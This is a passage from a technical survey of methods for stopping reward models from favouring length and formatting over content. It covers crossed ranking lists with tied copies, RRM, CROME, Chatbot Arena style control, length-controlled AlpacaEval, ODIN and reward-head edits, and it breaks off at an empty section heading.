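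DocReward's score is safe to use only for comparing versions of the same text. Training compares only such versions, so the score could also include an amount that depends on the text, such as a bonus for legal topics or even for good writing. That amount would cancel in every training pair, just as shared formatting does. It would also cancel when a developer picks the best of eight layouts of one text, but not when the developer compares a contract with a newsletter.

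### Crossing content with style

A list can train a reward model to put content before polish if it includes correct and wrong answers in each style, as the four answers about ice do. That list ranks both correct answers above both wrong ones and ties each answer with its restyled copy. Lists that vary only content or only polish don't teach this priority.

For the ties, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use the pairwise loss with a soft label of one half:

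$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the scores. (Their paper prints this term with an extra minus sign, which would drive the scores apart, but the explanation makes clear that the term is meant to bring them together.) *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adds ties to DPO in a similar way, so that a tied pair pulls the difference in implicit reward towards zero.

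The table shows how each comparison pushes the formatting bonus when correctness adds 1 to the reward. The bonus starts out positive in the middle column and at zero in the last.

| Comparison | Push if formatting adds 2 | Push if formatting adds 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, formatted beats wrong, plain | +0.05 | +0.27 |
| Correct, plain beats wrong, formatted | −0.73 | −0.27 |
| Correct beats wrong in the same style (two pairs) | 0 | 0 |
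| Restyled copies tie (two pairs) | −0.76 | 0 |
| Formatted copy beats plain copy (two pairs) | +0.24 | +1.00 |

With ties, the total push on an existing formatting bonus is about −1.4, and it falls to zero once the bonus is gone. Ranking the plain correct answer above the formatted wrong one shows that content outweighs formatting, and the ties show that formatting adds no value.

The last row replaces the ties with a strict ranking. A labeller who has to put one copy first may always choose the formatted one, in which case the loss pushes even an indifferent reward model towards formatting by +1.00. The ranking would still put both correct answers on top, so it would appear to reward content. Randomising the order of the copies avoids the bias on average but adds noise, and a full Plackett-Luce fit would treat the copies as independent evidence about correctness.

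Under the standard Plackett-Luce treatment of ties, two copies on their own provide no training signal, but a crossed list does. If correctness adds 2 to an answer's score, the chance that the two correct answers fill the top two places is 0.69 when formatting adds nothing, 0.63 when it adds 1 and 0.45 when it adds 2, so training favours a formatting bonus of zero.

However, that signal fades as the reward model gets better at content. If correctness adds 6 to the score and formatting adds 2, the plain correct answer beats the formatted wrong one 98% of the time, so this comparison pushes the formatting bonus down by only 0.02 in the pairwise loss. The explicit ties still push it down by 0.76. Without the ties, the model could keep a formatting bonus that does no harm when errors are blatant but decides the outcome when they are subtle.

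None of the studies in this section trains a Plackett-Luce loss on crossed lists with tied copies. RM-Bench uses a crossed design, but only for testing. Lee and colleagues' training lists come closest. They crossed answer quality with language but ranked the two versions of each answer strictly rather than as ties.

### Adding constructed comparisons to ordinary data

Most researchers have added individual comparisons to an existing dataset instead of building whole lists. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, did this without writing any new text. They took winning and losing responses to other prompts and used them as losers for the current prompt, so a plain answer about ice might beat a well-formatted answer about tides. If neither response was written for the prompt, they labelled the pair a tie. In the original data, the winner was longer in about 60% of pairs, and the added pairs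 made the lengths much more balanced.

Their reward model, which reads both responses together, improved from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench. Accuracy on difficult chat comparisons rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. A language model trained with the new reward model wrote answers averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5% when corrected for length, but only from 41.1% to 43.3% without the correction. Leaving out the ties lowered the corrected win rate by less than one percentage point.

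Pairing an on-topic answer with a polished but off-topic one trains a reward model to rank relevance above polish, but not correctness above polish. If the question is why ice floats, the model can reject an answer about tides without being able to tell a correct explanation from a wrong one.

Srivastava and colleagues' method, CROME, adds harder comparisons. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or clarity, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The improved version should rank above the original, and the original above the worsened one. CROME also pairs answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes RRM as weakening the influence of spurious features and CROME as strengthening the influence of genuine ones, though CROME's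 ties are also meant to weaken the influence of spurious features.

The next table gives RewardBench accuracy for Bradley-Terry reward models based on Gemma-2-9B, all of which started from UltraFeedback.

| Training | Average | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
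| CROME | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

CROME's lead over RRM comes mainly from safety, and it did worse than RRM on both kinds of chat. Its results on reWordBench are more relevant to polish, because that benchmark alters the text without changing its meaning. With reward models that compare two responses directly, CROME beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration, by up to 9.1 percentage points overall.

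The team also compared several ways of making ties, and all of them worked better than using no ties. The unrelated questions gave the best RewardBench score. Rewriting the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping the loser's style gave the best reWordBench score, and the resulting ties are close to the tied copies in a crossed list.

That difference may reflect a weakness in off-topic ties. If a reward model adds the same bonus for formatting to every answer, training on a tie between two irrelevant answers will remove the bonus. But a neural network could learn that formatting is worthless in irrelevant answers and still reward it in relevant ones. Training on ties between copies that answer the question rules this out.

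### When the added pairs all point one way

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied biases toward length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. To correct each bias, they found training pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the original winner as the preferred one. They fine-tuned four reward models on these pairs and measured how often each model disagreed with the majority of human raters about pairs that differed mainly in the targeted feature.

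On average, disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting. The reward models had favoured lists about as often as people did, so the correction made them favour lists too little. Disagreement about flattery also rose, from 40.6% to 44.4%.

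The crossed table shows how this can happen. The added pairs all resemble a plain correct answer beating a formatted wrong one, which pushes the formatting bonus down by 0.27 even when it is already zero. A crossed list balances this by also including a formatted correct answer that beats a plain wrong one. Without that second comparison, or a tie, the reward model learns to penalize formatting instead of giving it no weight.

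*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses restyled copies without labelling them. For each training pair, simple rules strip surface features such as formatting from the winning response. If this changes the winner's lead or reverses the preference, the current reward model must be relying on those features, so the pair counts for less in the next update. For example, if the lead shifts by 0.6 points without reversing, the pair's weight falls from 1 to 0.4.

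With a reward model based on Qwen3-4B, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, while accuracy on easy comparisons barely changed (91.3% to 91.1%). By the rough calculation used earlier for RM-Bench, style had counted about 1.3 times as much as correctness and now counted about the same. The gain for an 8-billion-parameter model was smaller, from 49.8% to 54.4%. Fixing the weights before training lowered hard accuracy to 38.5%, so they have to be updated as the model changes.

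### Rewrites that change more than the style

All these methods depend on edits that change one thing at a time, but language models often change more. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of padding, the original says that regular exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds that the exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day and that it lowers cortisol. These additions are new information, so labelling the pair a tie would teach the reward model to ignore content.

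Removing polish can cause the opposite problem, a loss of content. Wang and colleagues describe RM-Bench's plainer versions as rewrites of the markdown originals, which may explain why its plain answer about Schrödinger's cat is missing details. Liu, Miao and colleagues acknowledge that even their rule-based edits sometimes remove useful information or leave the formatting in place. A badly edited copy does less damage in their method because it can only reduce a pair's weight, not create a false label.

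*RATE* (2024), a method for measuring what a reward model responds to, corrects for unintended changes by rewriting twice. To test formatting, we would have a language model add formatting to a plain answer, then remove it again, and compare the two rewrites. If the rewriter also fixes grammar or softens the tone, it has probably done so in both versions, and the effect cancels. The second rewrite can't restore a fact that the first one dropped, but both versions then lack it. Bharadwaj and colleagues built their test pairs this way.

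### Traces of the editing

A model can use a rewriter's habits as a shortcut if the rewritten versions always win or always lose. In the caption chains, the less edited caption always wins, and in Bharadwaj and colleagues' added pairs, the rewritten response always loses. CROME is better balanced because rewritten answers win when the rewrite improved them and lose when it damaged them.

Reward models' scores seem to depend partly on which language model wrote a text. To estimate how strongly a response showed a particular model's style, *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how much more likely the response was under that model than under a panel of models. Every reward model's scores correlated with this measure. The correlations were weak, accounting for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, but between 4% and 16% for some individual models.

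Developers can check for traces before training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) describes two tests for constructed pairs. The first is to train a simple classifier to pick the winner from style features alone. If it does much better than chance, the pairs contain a shortcut. The second is to paraphrase both responses and check whether reward models still choose correctly. In that benchmark, paraphrasing changed the accuracy of six reward models by no more than 2.1 percentage points, so they weren't relying on the original wording. For caption chains, a similar test would be to rank the captions without the video.

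### Styles nobody listed

A crossed list removes only preferences for the stylistic features it varies. If the copies differ only in headings and bold text, any bonus for emojis or a confident tone remains. Covering every style would take many copies. Reward models also differ in which kinds of polish they favour, so a list designed for one may miss the bias of another.

CROME and RRM use whatever stylistic differences already exist between the answers, so nobody has to name them. Srivastava and colleagues support this approach with a theorem in which the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features. However, the theorem assumes that content never influences style, and they acknowledge in their discussion that it can. For example, a procedure with seven steps is more likely to need a numbered list than one with two. Covering a broad range of stylistic differences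 also requires off-topic answers, and training on these may not teach a model to ignore style in the cases where that matters.

### Prompts for which format matters

Labeling restyled copies as tied is correct only if the format makes no difference to the reader. The label would be wrong for Brick and colleagues' drug-risk tables, for a message of condolence, or when the user asked for a table. Bharadwaj and colleagues' result for lists shows that applying a correction to every prompt can move a reward model further from what people want.

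A developer could instead let the labels depend on the prompt, labeling the copies as tied when the question is purely factual and having people rank them when the format might help. Someone then has to decide which kind each prompt is, and a reward model that learns the distinction will again have a single score in which a useful table can make up for a small error. Keeping a separate score for presentation, as DocReward does, avoids that trade-off until the developer chooses how to combine the scores.

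## Can polish be measured and removed when it was not held fixed?

Most preference data already exists, and the people who collected it let content and polish vary together. A developer who can't add restyled copies of the responses can still count the words, headings and bold phrases in each one, estimate their effect on preferences and try to subtract it. This works best on leaderboards, which score whole models instead of single responses.

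### Adding style to a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to its users' votes, with one score for each language model. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group behind the site added four measurements of each response to the regression: its length and its numbers of markdown headers, lists and bold phrases. The chance that model A's response beats model B's becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^\top z\big)$$

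Here $\beta$ is a model's strength, $z$ holds the differences in style, and $\gamma$ holds the effect of each difference. The strengths then compare models as if their responses had the same style. The differences are relative, so for lengths $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ the regression uses $(\ell_A-\ell_B)/(\ell_A+\ell_B)$, which it then normalises. An extra 20 tokens therefore counts about 17 times as much between responses of 20 and 40 tokens as between responses of 500 and 520.

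| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the normalised features have a standard deviation of one, a response that is one standard deviation longer than its rival has 28% higher odds of winning. Adding length to the regression cuts the markdown coefficients by 45% to 72%, so a large part of the apparent preference for markdown was a preference for longer answers. Some of the length coefficient could likewise reflect something the regression leaves out, such as completeness.

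Style control moved several models a long way:

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5th to 2nd | 2nd to 3rd |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6th to 4th | 2nd to 1st |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6th to 6th | 4th to 3rd |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16th to 10th | 14th to 7th |
| GPT-4o mini | 6th to 11th | 4th to 11th |
| Grok-2-mini | 6th to 18th | 5th to 13th |

The regression can separate style from strength because it gives each model one constant for all its responses, which doesn't change with the length of a response. Suppose A wins 62% of votes when only its answer has formatting, and 50% when only B's does. The log-odds of A winning are 0.49 and 0. Half their sum, 0.245, is A's lead in strength, and half their difference, also 0.245, is the effect of formatting. If both answers had the same formatting, A would win 56% of the time.

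In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added controls for emojis and tone. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort responses into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Length still had by far the largest coefficient (0.238). The coefficient for emojis was almost zero (−0.004), and those for tone ranged from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

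Tone is awkward to subtract because it can be part of a good answer. In their raw win rates, very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative ones also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Chen, Chiang and colleagues suggest that some users had asked the model to make fun of them, which calls for a harsh tone.

Other leaderboards now use similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a correction that also adjusts for loading time. According to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* page, the style-controlled ranking was the Arena's default view for text in October 2026.

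### Asking what would happen at equal length

AlpacaEval compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, modelled the judge's preferences with three terms:

$$P(m \succ b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{\text{std}(\ell_m-\ell_b)} + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

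The $\theta$ terms represent the strengths of the model and the baseline, the $\tanh$ term represents length, and $\gamma_x$ represents the difficulty of prompt $x$. Because $\tanh$ flattens out, extra length matters less and less. After fitting the equation, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate.

The correction was tested by asking models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Before the correction, a GPT-4 Turbo preview, which was also the baseline, won between 22.9% and 64.3% of comparisons, depending on the instruction. Afterwards, the range narrowed to 41.9% to 51.6%. The win rate of an older GPT-4 version that wrote short answers rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, which moved it up 20 places in the ranking.

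The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Agreement with the Arena is limited evidence that the corrected score measures content, because Arena voters favour length too. But the increase suggests that the uncorrected judge favoured length more than they did.

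A correction like this also creates a new way to cheat. A developer could truncate answers whenever the model was doing badly. Short answers would then lose often, the regression would attribute the losses to length, and the correction would raise the model's score to compensate. Dubois and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on $\phi$, so that the fit attributes poor results first to the model's strength and only then to length.

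### From pairs to rankings, and from models to responses

Style control extends easily to ranked lists. If $m_k$ is the model that wrote the response in place $k$, and $z_k$ describes that response's style, the Plackett-Luce version is

$$P = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{\beta_{m_k} + \gamma^\top z_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\beta_{m_j} + \gamma^\top z_j}}$$

This is the rank-ordered logit with attributes that Stata fits to rankings of job applicants. The only adjustment is to the style features, because the Arena's relative difference exists only for pairs, and a list needs a number for each response. Half the logarithm of the length is a natural choice, since

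$$\frac{\ell_A-\ell_B}{\ell_A+\ell_B} = \tanh\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\log\ell_A - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\ell_B\Big)$$

When one response is twice as long as the other, the two measures give 0.33 and 0.35. They diverge for extreme ratios, where the logarithm keeps growing.

The same trick fails for a reward model. Replace the constant $\beta_m$ with a neural network's score, $r_\theta(x,y)$, and the network can count the headings itself. For any number $c$,

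$$r_\theta(x,y) + \gamma z(y) = \big[r_\theta(x,y) + c\,z(y)\big] + (\gamma - c)\,z(y)$$

Suppose a reward model adds a style term to a network's score, and formatting is worth 2 points. The style term might contribute both points, or the network might contribute both while the style term stays at zero. Every response gets the same total either way, so the two versions fit every ranking equally well. A developer who then deletes the style term could remove all of the bonus or none of it. The training objective therefore needs an extra rule about where the bonus should go.

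### Training two scores and keeping one

A reward model's scores can correlate strongly with length even when its training data is carefully selected. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 for a standard Bradley-Terry model trained on about 80,000 Skywork preference pairs.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, supply the missing rule. Their reward model has two outputs, a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$, which share the rest of the network. It learns to rank responses by the sum of the two, with penalties that sort the information between them:

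$$L = L_{\text{rank}}(r^Q + r^L) + \lambda_L\big(|\rho(r^Q,\ell)| - \rho(r^L,\ell)\big) + \lambda_O\,|w_Q^\top w_L|$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation within a training batch, and $w_Q$ and $w_L$ are the final weights that produce the two scores. The middle term pushes the length score to follow length and the quality score to be uncorrelated with it. The last term pushes the two sets of weights to be perpendicular. Setting $w_Q$ to zero would satisfy both penalties, so the team also fixes the size of the weights. After training, they discard the length score.

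The next table compares the quality score with a standard reward model on held-out OpenAssistant data, in which the longer response won 66% of the time.

| Reward model | Rank correlation with length | Accuracy | Accuracy when the winner is longer | Accuracy when the winner is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.42 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 0.01 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation almost vanished and accuracy barely changed, but the quality score still did much worse on pairs where the winner was shorter. Labels for those pairs may be noisier. The penalty may also contribute, because it computes the correlation separately among winners and among losers and never compares two responses to the same prompt. If the winner were longer in every pair, the network could score every winner 1 and every loser 0 by checking which answers were long for their prompt, and it would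 incur no penalty.

In reinforcement learning, models trained with ODIN got better GPT-4 ratings at most answer lengths than models trained with a standard reward model, even when the standard runs used a length penalty and other tricks. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred ODIN's.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues replaced length with a count of bold phrases or list items. Fewer than 2% of the responses in their data had bold text, so many batches contained none and the correlation became unstable. They solved this by grouping the pairs with bold text together and skipping the penalty for other batches. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the formatted version of a response, and its accuracy on RewardBench after they removed pairs in which only one response had the formatting.

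| Reward model | Bold | Lists | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Two scores for bold, ungrouped | 56.0% | – | 84.2% | 63.3% | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| Two scores for bold, grouped | 54.5% | – | 98.0% | 72.5% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
| Two scores for bold and lists, grouped | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
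| Standard, formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |

According to its text, the paper keeps the formatting score, but that must be a slip, since a score trained to follow bold text couldn't produce these results. Deleting every pair that contained formatting also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model worse at everything else. With grouping, two scores removed the bias with almost no downside. This is the most convincing result for formatting among the methods here, though it covers only the patterns somebody thought to count.

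### Correcting the score after training

Retraining a reward model takes a lot of compute, so other researchers correct its rewards after training. The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each character in the response. A more flexible one estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts that instead.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, intervene on the reward model's neurons instead. Using 500 RewardBench examples, they find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text. They then hold those neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their median values while the model scores a response. This estimates a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of a response on its reward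 when the intermediate steps that carry style stay fixed.

In one example, FsfairX gave a score of −3.031 to an elaborate answer that attributed leaves changing colour to a made-up "autumn hormone", and −3.047 to a short correct answer. After the intervention, the correct answer scored 0.06 points higher than the elaborate one.

They compared the three corrections on RM-Bench, then used the corrected scores to label data for DPO training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These are the results for FsfairX, with AlpacaEval win rates in the last columns:

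| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Win rate, length-controlled | Win rate, uncorrected | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 37.8% | 49.7% | 2,368 |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 44.0% | 46.9% | 1,881 |
| Length curve | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 43.1% | 47.1% | 1,929 |
| Neurons held at medians | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 39.5% | 51.2% | 2,345 |

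A reward model without a style bonus would have roughly equal accuracy in all three groups, since only the bonus separates them. Removing the bonus therefore has to lower easy accuracy, except for any part that comes from longer responses being more informative. Shinoda and colleagues treat this drop as a drawback and present their method as free of such trade-offs. But holding the neurons at their medians left FsfairX's 40-point gap between easy and hard accuracy intact, so it avoided the trade-off mainly by changing very little. The length curve overcorrected and made FsfairX prefer plain answers, with hard accuracy 20 points above easy accuracy. On GRM, a smaller reward model, the same curve gave 69.5%, 70.2% and 67.0%, close to the ideal pattern.

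### Editing the reward head

Many reward models end in a linear layer, the reward head, which multiplies the network's internal summary of a response, $h$, by a list of weights, $w$. If a direction in the space of summaries corresponds to length, a developer can reduce the weight on that direction without changing the rest of the network.

BiasReducer, the method Liu, Miao and colleagues propose, first trains an encoder to represent attributes such as length and confidence, using natural differences between responses and rewrites that lengthen or shorten them. For each attribute $a$, it then calculates the direction $C_a$ in which the summaries vary with that attribute, and edits the head:

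$$w_a(\lambda) = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C_a}{C_a^\top C_a + \epsilon}\,C_a$$

The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. At $\lambda = 1$, the edit removes essentially all of the head's component along $C_a$. The team picks the strength that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, BiasReducer selects edits based on how strongly the rewards vary with each attribute and how much each edit would change the rewards. This selection doesn't require data on which responses people preferred.

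The table gives averages over five reward models, with a version of RRM's retraining for comparison.

| Method | RM-Bench, hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| RRM retraining | 56.8% | 37.6% | 71.6% |
| BiasReducer, one edit | 58.7% | 48.5% | 73.0% |
| BiasReducer, several edits | 60.8% | 50.8% | 73.9% |

The edits beat retraining on every benchmark, and language models trained with the edited rewards wrote less padding at about the same judged quality. However, RM-Bench's hard group and Arena-StyleConflict contain only pairs in which the more elaborate response should lose. A reward model that had been overcorrected to favor plain answers would also do well on them, as FsfairX did with the length curve. The limit on lost accuracy offers some protection, but it is imperfect because a justified correction will lower accuracy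 on the ordinary pairs if those pairs reward polish.

### How much do the directions overlap?

An edit affects only polish if the polish direction is perpendicular to the directions that represent content. Let $s$ and $c$ be directions of length 1 for style and content. Removing the style component changes the head's response to content from $w^\top c$ to

$$w^\top c - (w^\top s)(s^\top c)$$

Suppose the head responds equally to $s$ and $c$, and the cosine between them, $s^\top c$, is 0.4. The edit then reduces the reward for an improvement in content by 40%.

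In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) measured a related overlap in eight reward models. They paired sound answers, mostly on law and compliance, with versions of similar length that contained a flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat. For each kind of flaw, they took the pairs in which the reward model preferred the flawed answer and averaged the shift in its internal summary from the sound answer to the flawed one. They also estimated a style direction by contrasting the longest quarter of sound answers with the shortest quarter.

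The average cosine between the flaw directions and the style direction was 0.40, ranging from 0.17 to 0.65. Unrelated directions in such a large space would have a cosine near zero. The reward head's cosine with the flaw directions averaged 0.24, partly because the researchers had selected pairs in which the flawed answer scored higher. Across all pairs, this cosine was −0.05.

They then removed different components from the reward head and measured how often it preferred the sound answer. Removing the style direction alone lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points on the targeted flaws. Removing the flaw directions without their style component raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the whole flaw directions raised it by 16.7. The small effect of style alone is unsurprising, since the pairs had similar lengths and layouts. The result for one small reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, is more worrying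 for style edits. Removing its style direction lowered the rate by 15.4 points on the targeted flaws and 11.2 on the others. A contrast between long and short sound answers probably captures completeness as well as padding.

HARVE's full edit removes the flaw directions together. It raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons for seven of the eight reward models, by as much as 20.7 points for RM-Mistral-7B. The effect varied by subject. GRM-3B's accuracy on hard chat comparisons rose from 31.8% to 64.3%, but its accuracy in mathematics fell from 36.2% to 28.9%.

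### Tracing the bias to training pairs

Wang, Donoway and Murfet correct the training data instead of the finished network, without adding or rewriting any pairs. They sample many slightly altered copies of a trained reward model and check whether the copies that fit a given training pair better also do better on each part of RM-Bench. This covariance, with its sign reversed, is the pair's susceptibility, an estimate of how the benchmark loss would change if the pair had more weight. With the susceptibilities in a matrix $\hat\chi$ and the desired changes in a list $d\mu$, the weight of pair $j$ is

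$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,\big(\hat\chi^{\dagger} d\mu\big)_j$$

Here $\hat\chi^{\dagger}$ is a pseudo-inverse, which finds the smallest reweighting that should produce the desired changes, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of that reweighting. The team chose weights intended to raise the loss on easy comparisons and lower it on hard ones, then retrained the reward model. About 5% of the pairs received negative weights, and the team swapped the winner and loser in those pairs.

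| RM-Bench domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 87.6% to 73.6% | 70.6% to 69.1% | 42.4% to 56.6% |
| Chat | 90.5% to 65.5% | 73.2% to 74.3% | 29.9% to 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% to 73.2% | 52.2% to 52.9% | 29.1% to 29.4% |
| Maths | 88.7% to 77.3% | 60.6% to 58.4% | 21.4% to 35.2% |
| Safe requests that sound alarming | 96.3% to 52.2% | 92.2% to 75.4% | 74.9% to 89.1% |

By the rough calculation used earlier, style went from outweighing correctness to counting about half as much as correctness. In chat, easy and hard accuracy were almost equal. The results for code did not change. On harmless requests that sound alarming, the reward model became biased towards short responses, and its accuracy fell 17 points even when the styles matched.

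The team looked for the cause among 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal. In these pairs, the longer response is usually better because it answers the question, so a method that discounts longer winners also discounts helpfulness. An ablation confirmed that a small class of pairs caused most of the damage. Setting a separate target for each domain gave a smaller gain on hard comparisons than the simpler target (10.2 points instead of 14.2) but raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points. It also lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target.

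These gains should be discounted somewhat, because the targets and the test both came from RM-Bench. The weights also seem to act mainly on length. Among pairs of similar length, they barely correlated with bullets, headers or numbered lists. But they weren't equivalent to weighting by length alone, which overshot and hurt performance on RewardBench 2 more.

### Rating the attributes separately

All the methods so far estimate content quality from a single overall preference. A developer can also collect separate ratings of correctness, helpfulness and verbosity, and train a reward model to predict each. These ratings add information about content that a ranking doesn't contain.

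The ratings help only if raters can judge each attribute separately. *Style Over Substance* (2025), the published version of Wu and Aji's study, proposes a separate leaderboard score for each attribute. Rating the attributes separately made language models much better judges of factual accuracy. Crowd workers didn't improve significantly, and a separate accuracy rating is unreliable when the rater doesn't check the facts.

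How the ratings are combined matters too. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found less bias towards formatting in UltraFeedback than in other datasets, perhaps because its preferences come from averaging GPT-4's ratings of truthfulness, honesty and similar qualities. But the reward model they trained on those preferences strongly favoured bold text, as did ArmoRM, which predicts separate attributes.

Good attribute ratings are scarce, while simple preferences are plentiful. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one network on both:

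$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(w_S^\top(f(y_w) - f(y_l))\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}\,\big\|W_M^\top f(y) - s\big\|^2$$

Here $f(y)$ is the network's summary of a prompt and response, $w_S$ turns it into an ordinary reward, and $W_M$ turns it into predicted attribute ratings, which should match the real ratings $s$. The preference and rating datasets don't need to contain the same responses. Training on the ratings helps the shared summary distinguish several aspects of quality, and training on the preferences helps position responses when ratings are few.

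In tests on prompts from a new source, this joint model outperformed ODIN. With ODIN, quality as estimated by a stronger "gold" reward model fell during reinforcement learning. The joint model also beat averaging the scores of two separately trained reward models, because weak attribute predictions dragged the average down. Using only its ordinary reward worked about as well as averaging in the attributes, so most of the benefit came from the shared summary. However, the gold model was trained on human preferences, so it may also favor polish.

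Zhang, Liu and colleagues also prove that a response's average attribute score is at least $c\,r_s - \varepsilon$, where $r_s$ is its ordinary reward and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. This guarantee is weak because the theorem assumes that the network's summaries are bounded, so the inequality always holds for some large enough $\varepsilon$ and is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is small. It also applies only to the average score, which can rise with fluency even as correctness falls.

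### When removing polish removes content

The safety results illustrate an objection to all methods that subtract a measured style. If better answers tend to be more polished, removing a score's relation to polish must also weaken its relation to content.

Suppose half the answers about ice are correct, and 80% of the correct ones have formatting but only 20% of the wrong ones do. Labellers care only about correctness, which is worth 2 points. To remove the correlation between score and formatting, we must subtract 1.2 points from every formatted answer.

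| Answer | True score | Score uncorrelated with formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and formatted | 2 | 0.8 |
| Correct and plain | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong and formatted | 0 | −1.2 |
| Wrong and plain | 0 | 0 |

Formatted and plain answers now have the same average, 0.4, but restyled copies no longer get equal scores. A language model trained on this score would learn to avoid formatting, and a formatted answer only slightly better than a plain one would score lower. Reward models may already have this problem. *One Bias After Another* found signs of over-correction in public reward models whose training had targeted length bias. Its own correction had to restore some reward to longer responses, up to 20% for the longest ones in one model.

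Leaderboards are less exposed to this problem, because each model's constant absorbs the average quality of its answers. The regression can still be biased, but only by variation within a model's answers. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and better. The group planned randomised trials to measure how much of the length effect is real.

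The most direct way to answer the objection is to measure the effect of style among answers of equal quality. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), which trains language models on reasoning problems, estimates how scores change with length separately for correct and incorrect answers, and subtracts only those trends. This preserves the gap between correct and incorrect answers. In the ice example, formatting makes no difference within either group, so nothing is subtracted and the true scores are unchanged. If labellers had added 1 point for formatting, formatted answers would score 1 point higher within each group, and the method would subtract that point. The strength of the correction still matters, because the trained model's answers became longer or shorter depending on how the corrected reward still varied with length.

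This solution requires knowing which answers are correct, as in mathematics with known solutions. Where answers are only better or worse, a trend within the correct group may still reflect completeness. ODIN's penalty is a rough substitute, since it removes the correlation with length among winners and among losers without needing to know which answers are correct. But a winning answer isn't necessarily correct, and if length helped decide which answers won, part of its effect is in the difference between winners and losers, which the penalty doesn't remove.

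### Attaching the methods to a listwise loss

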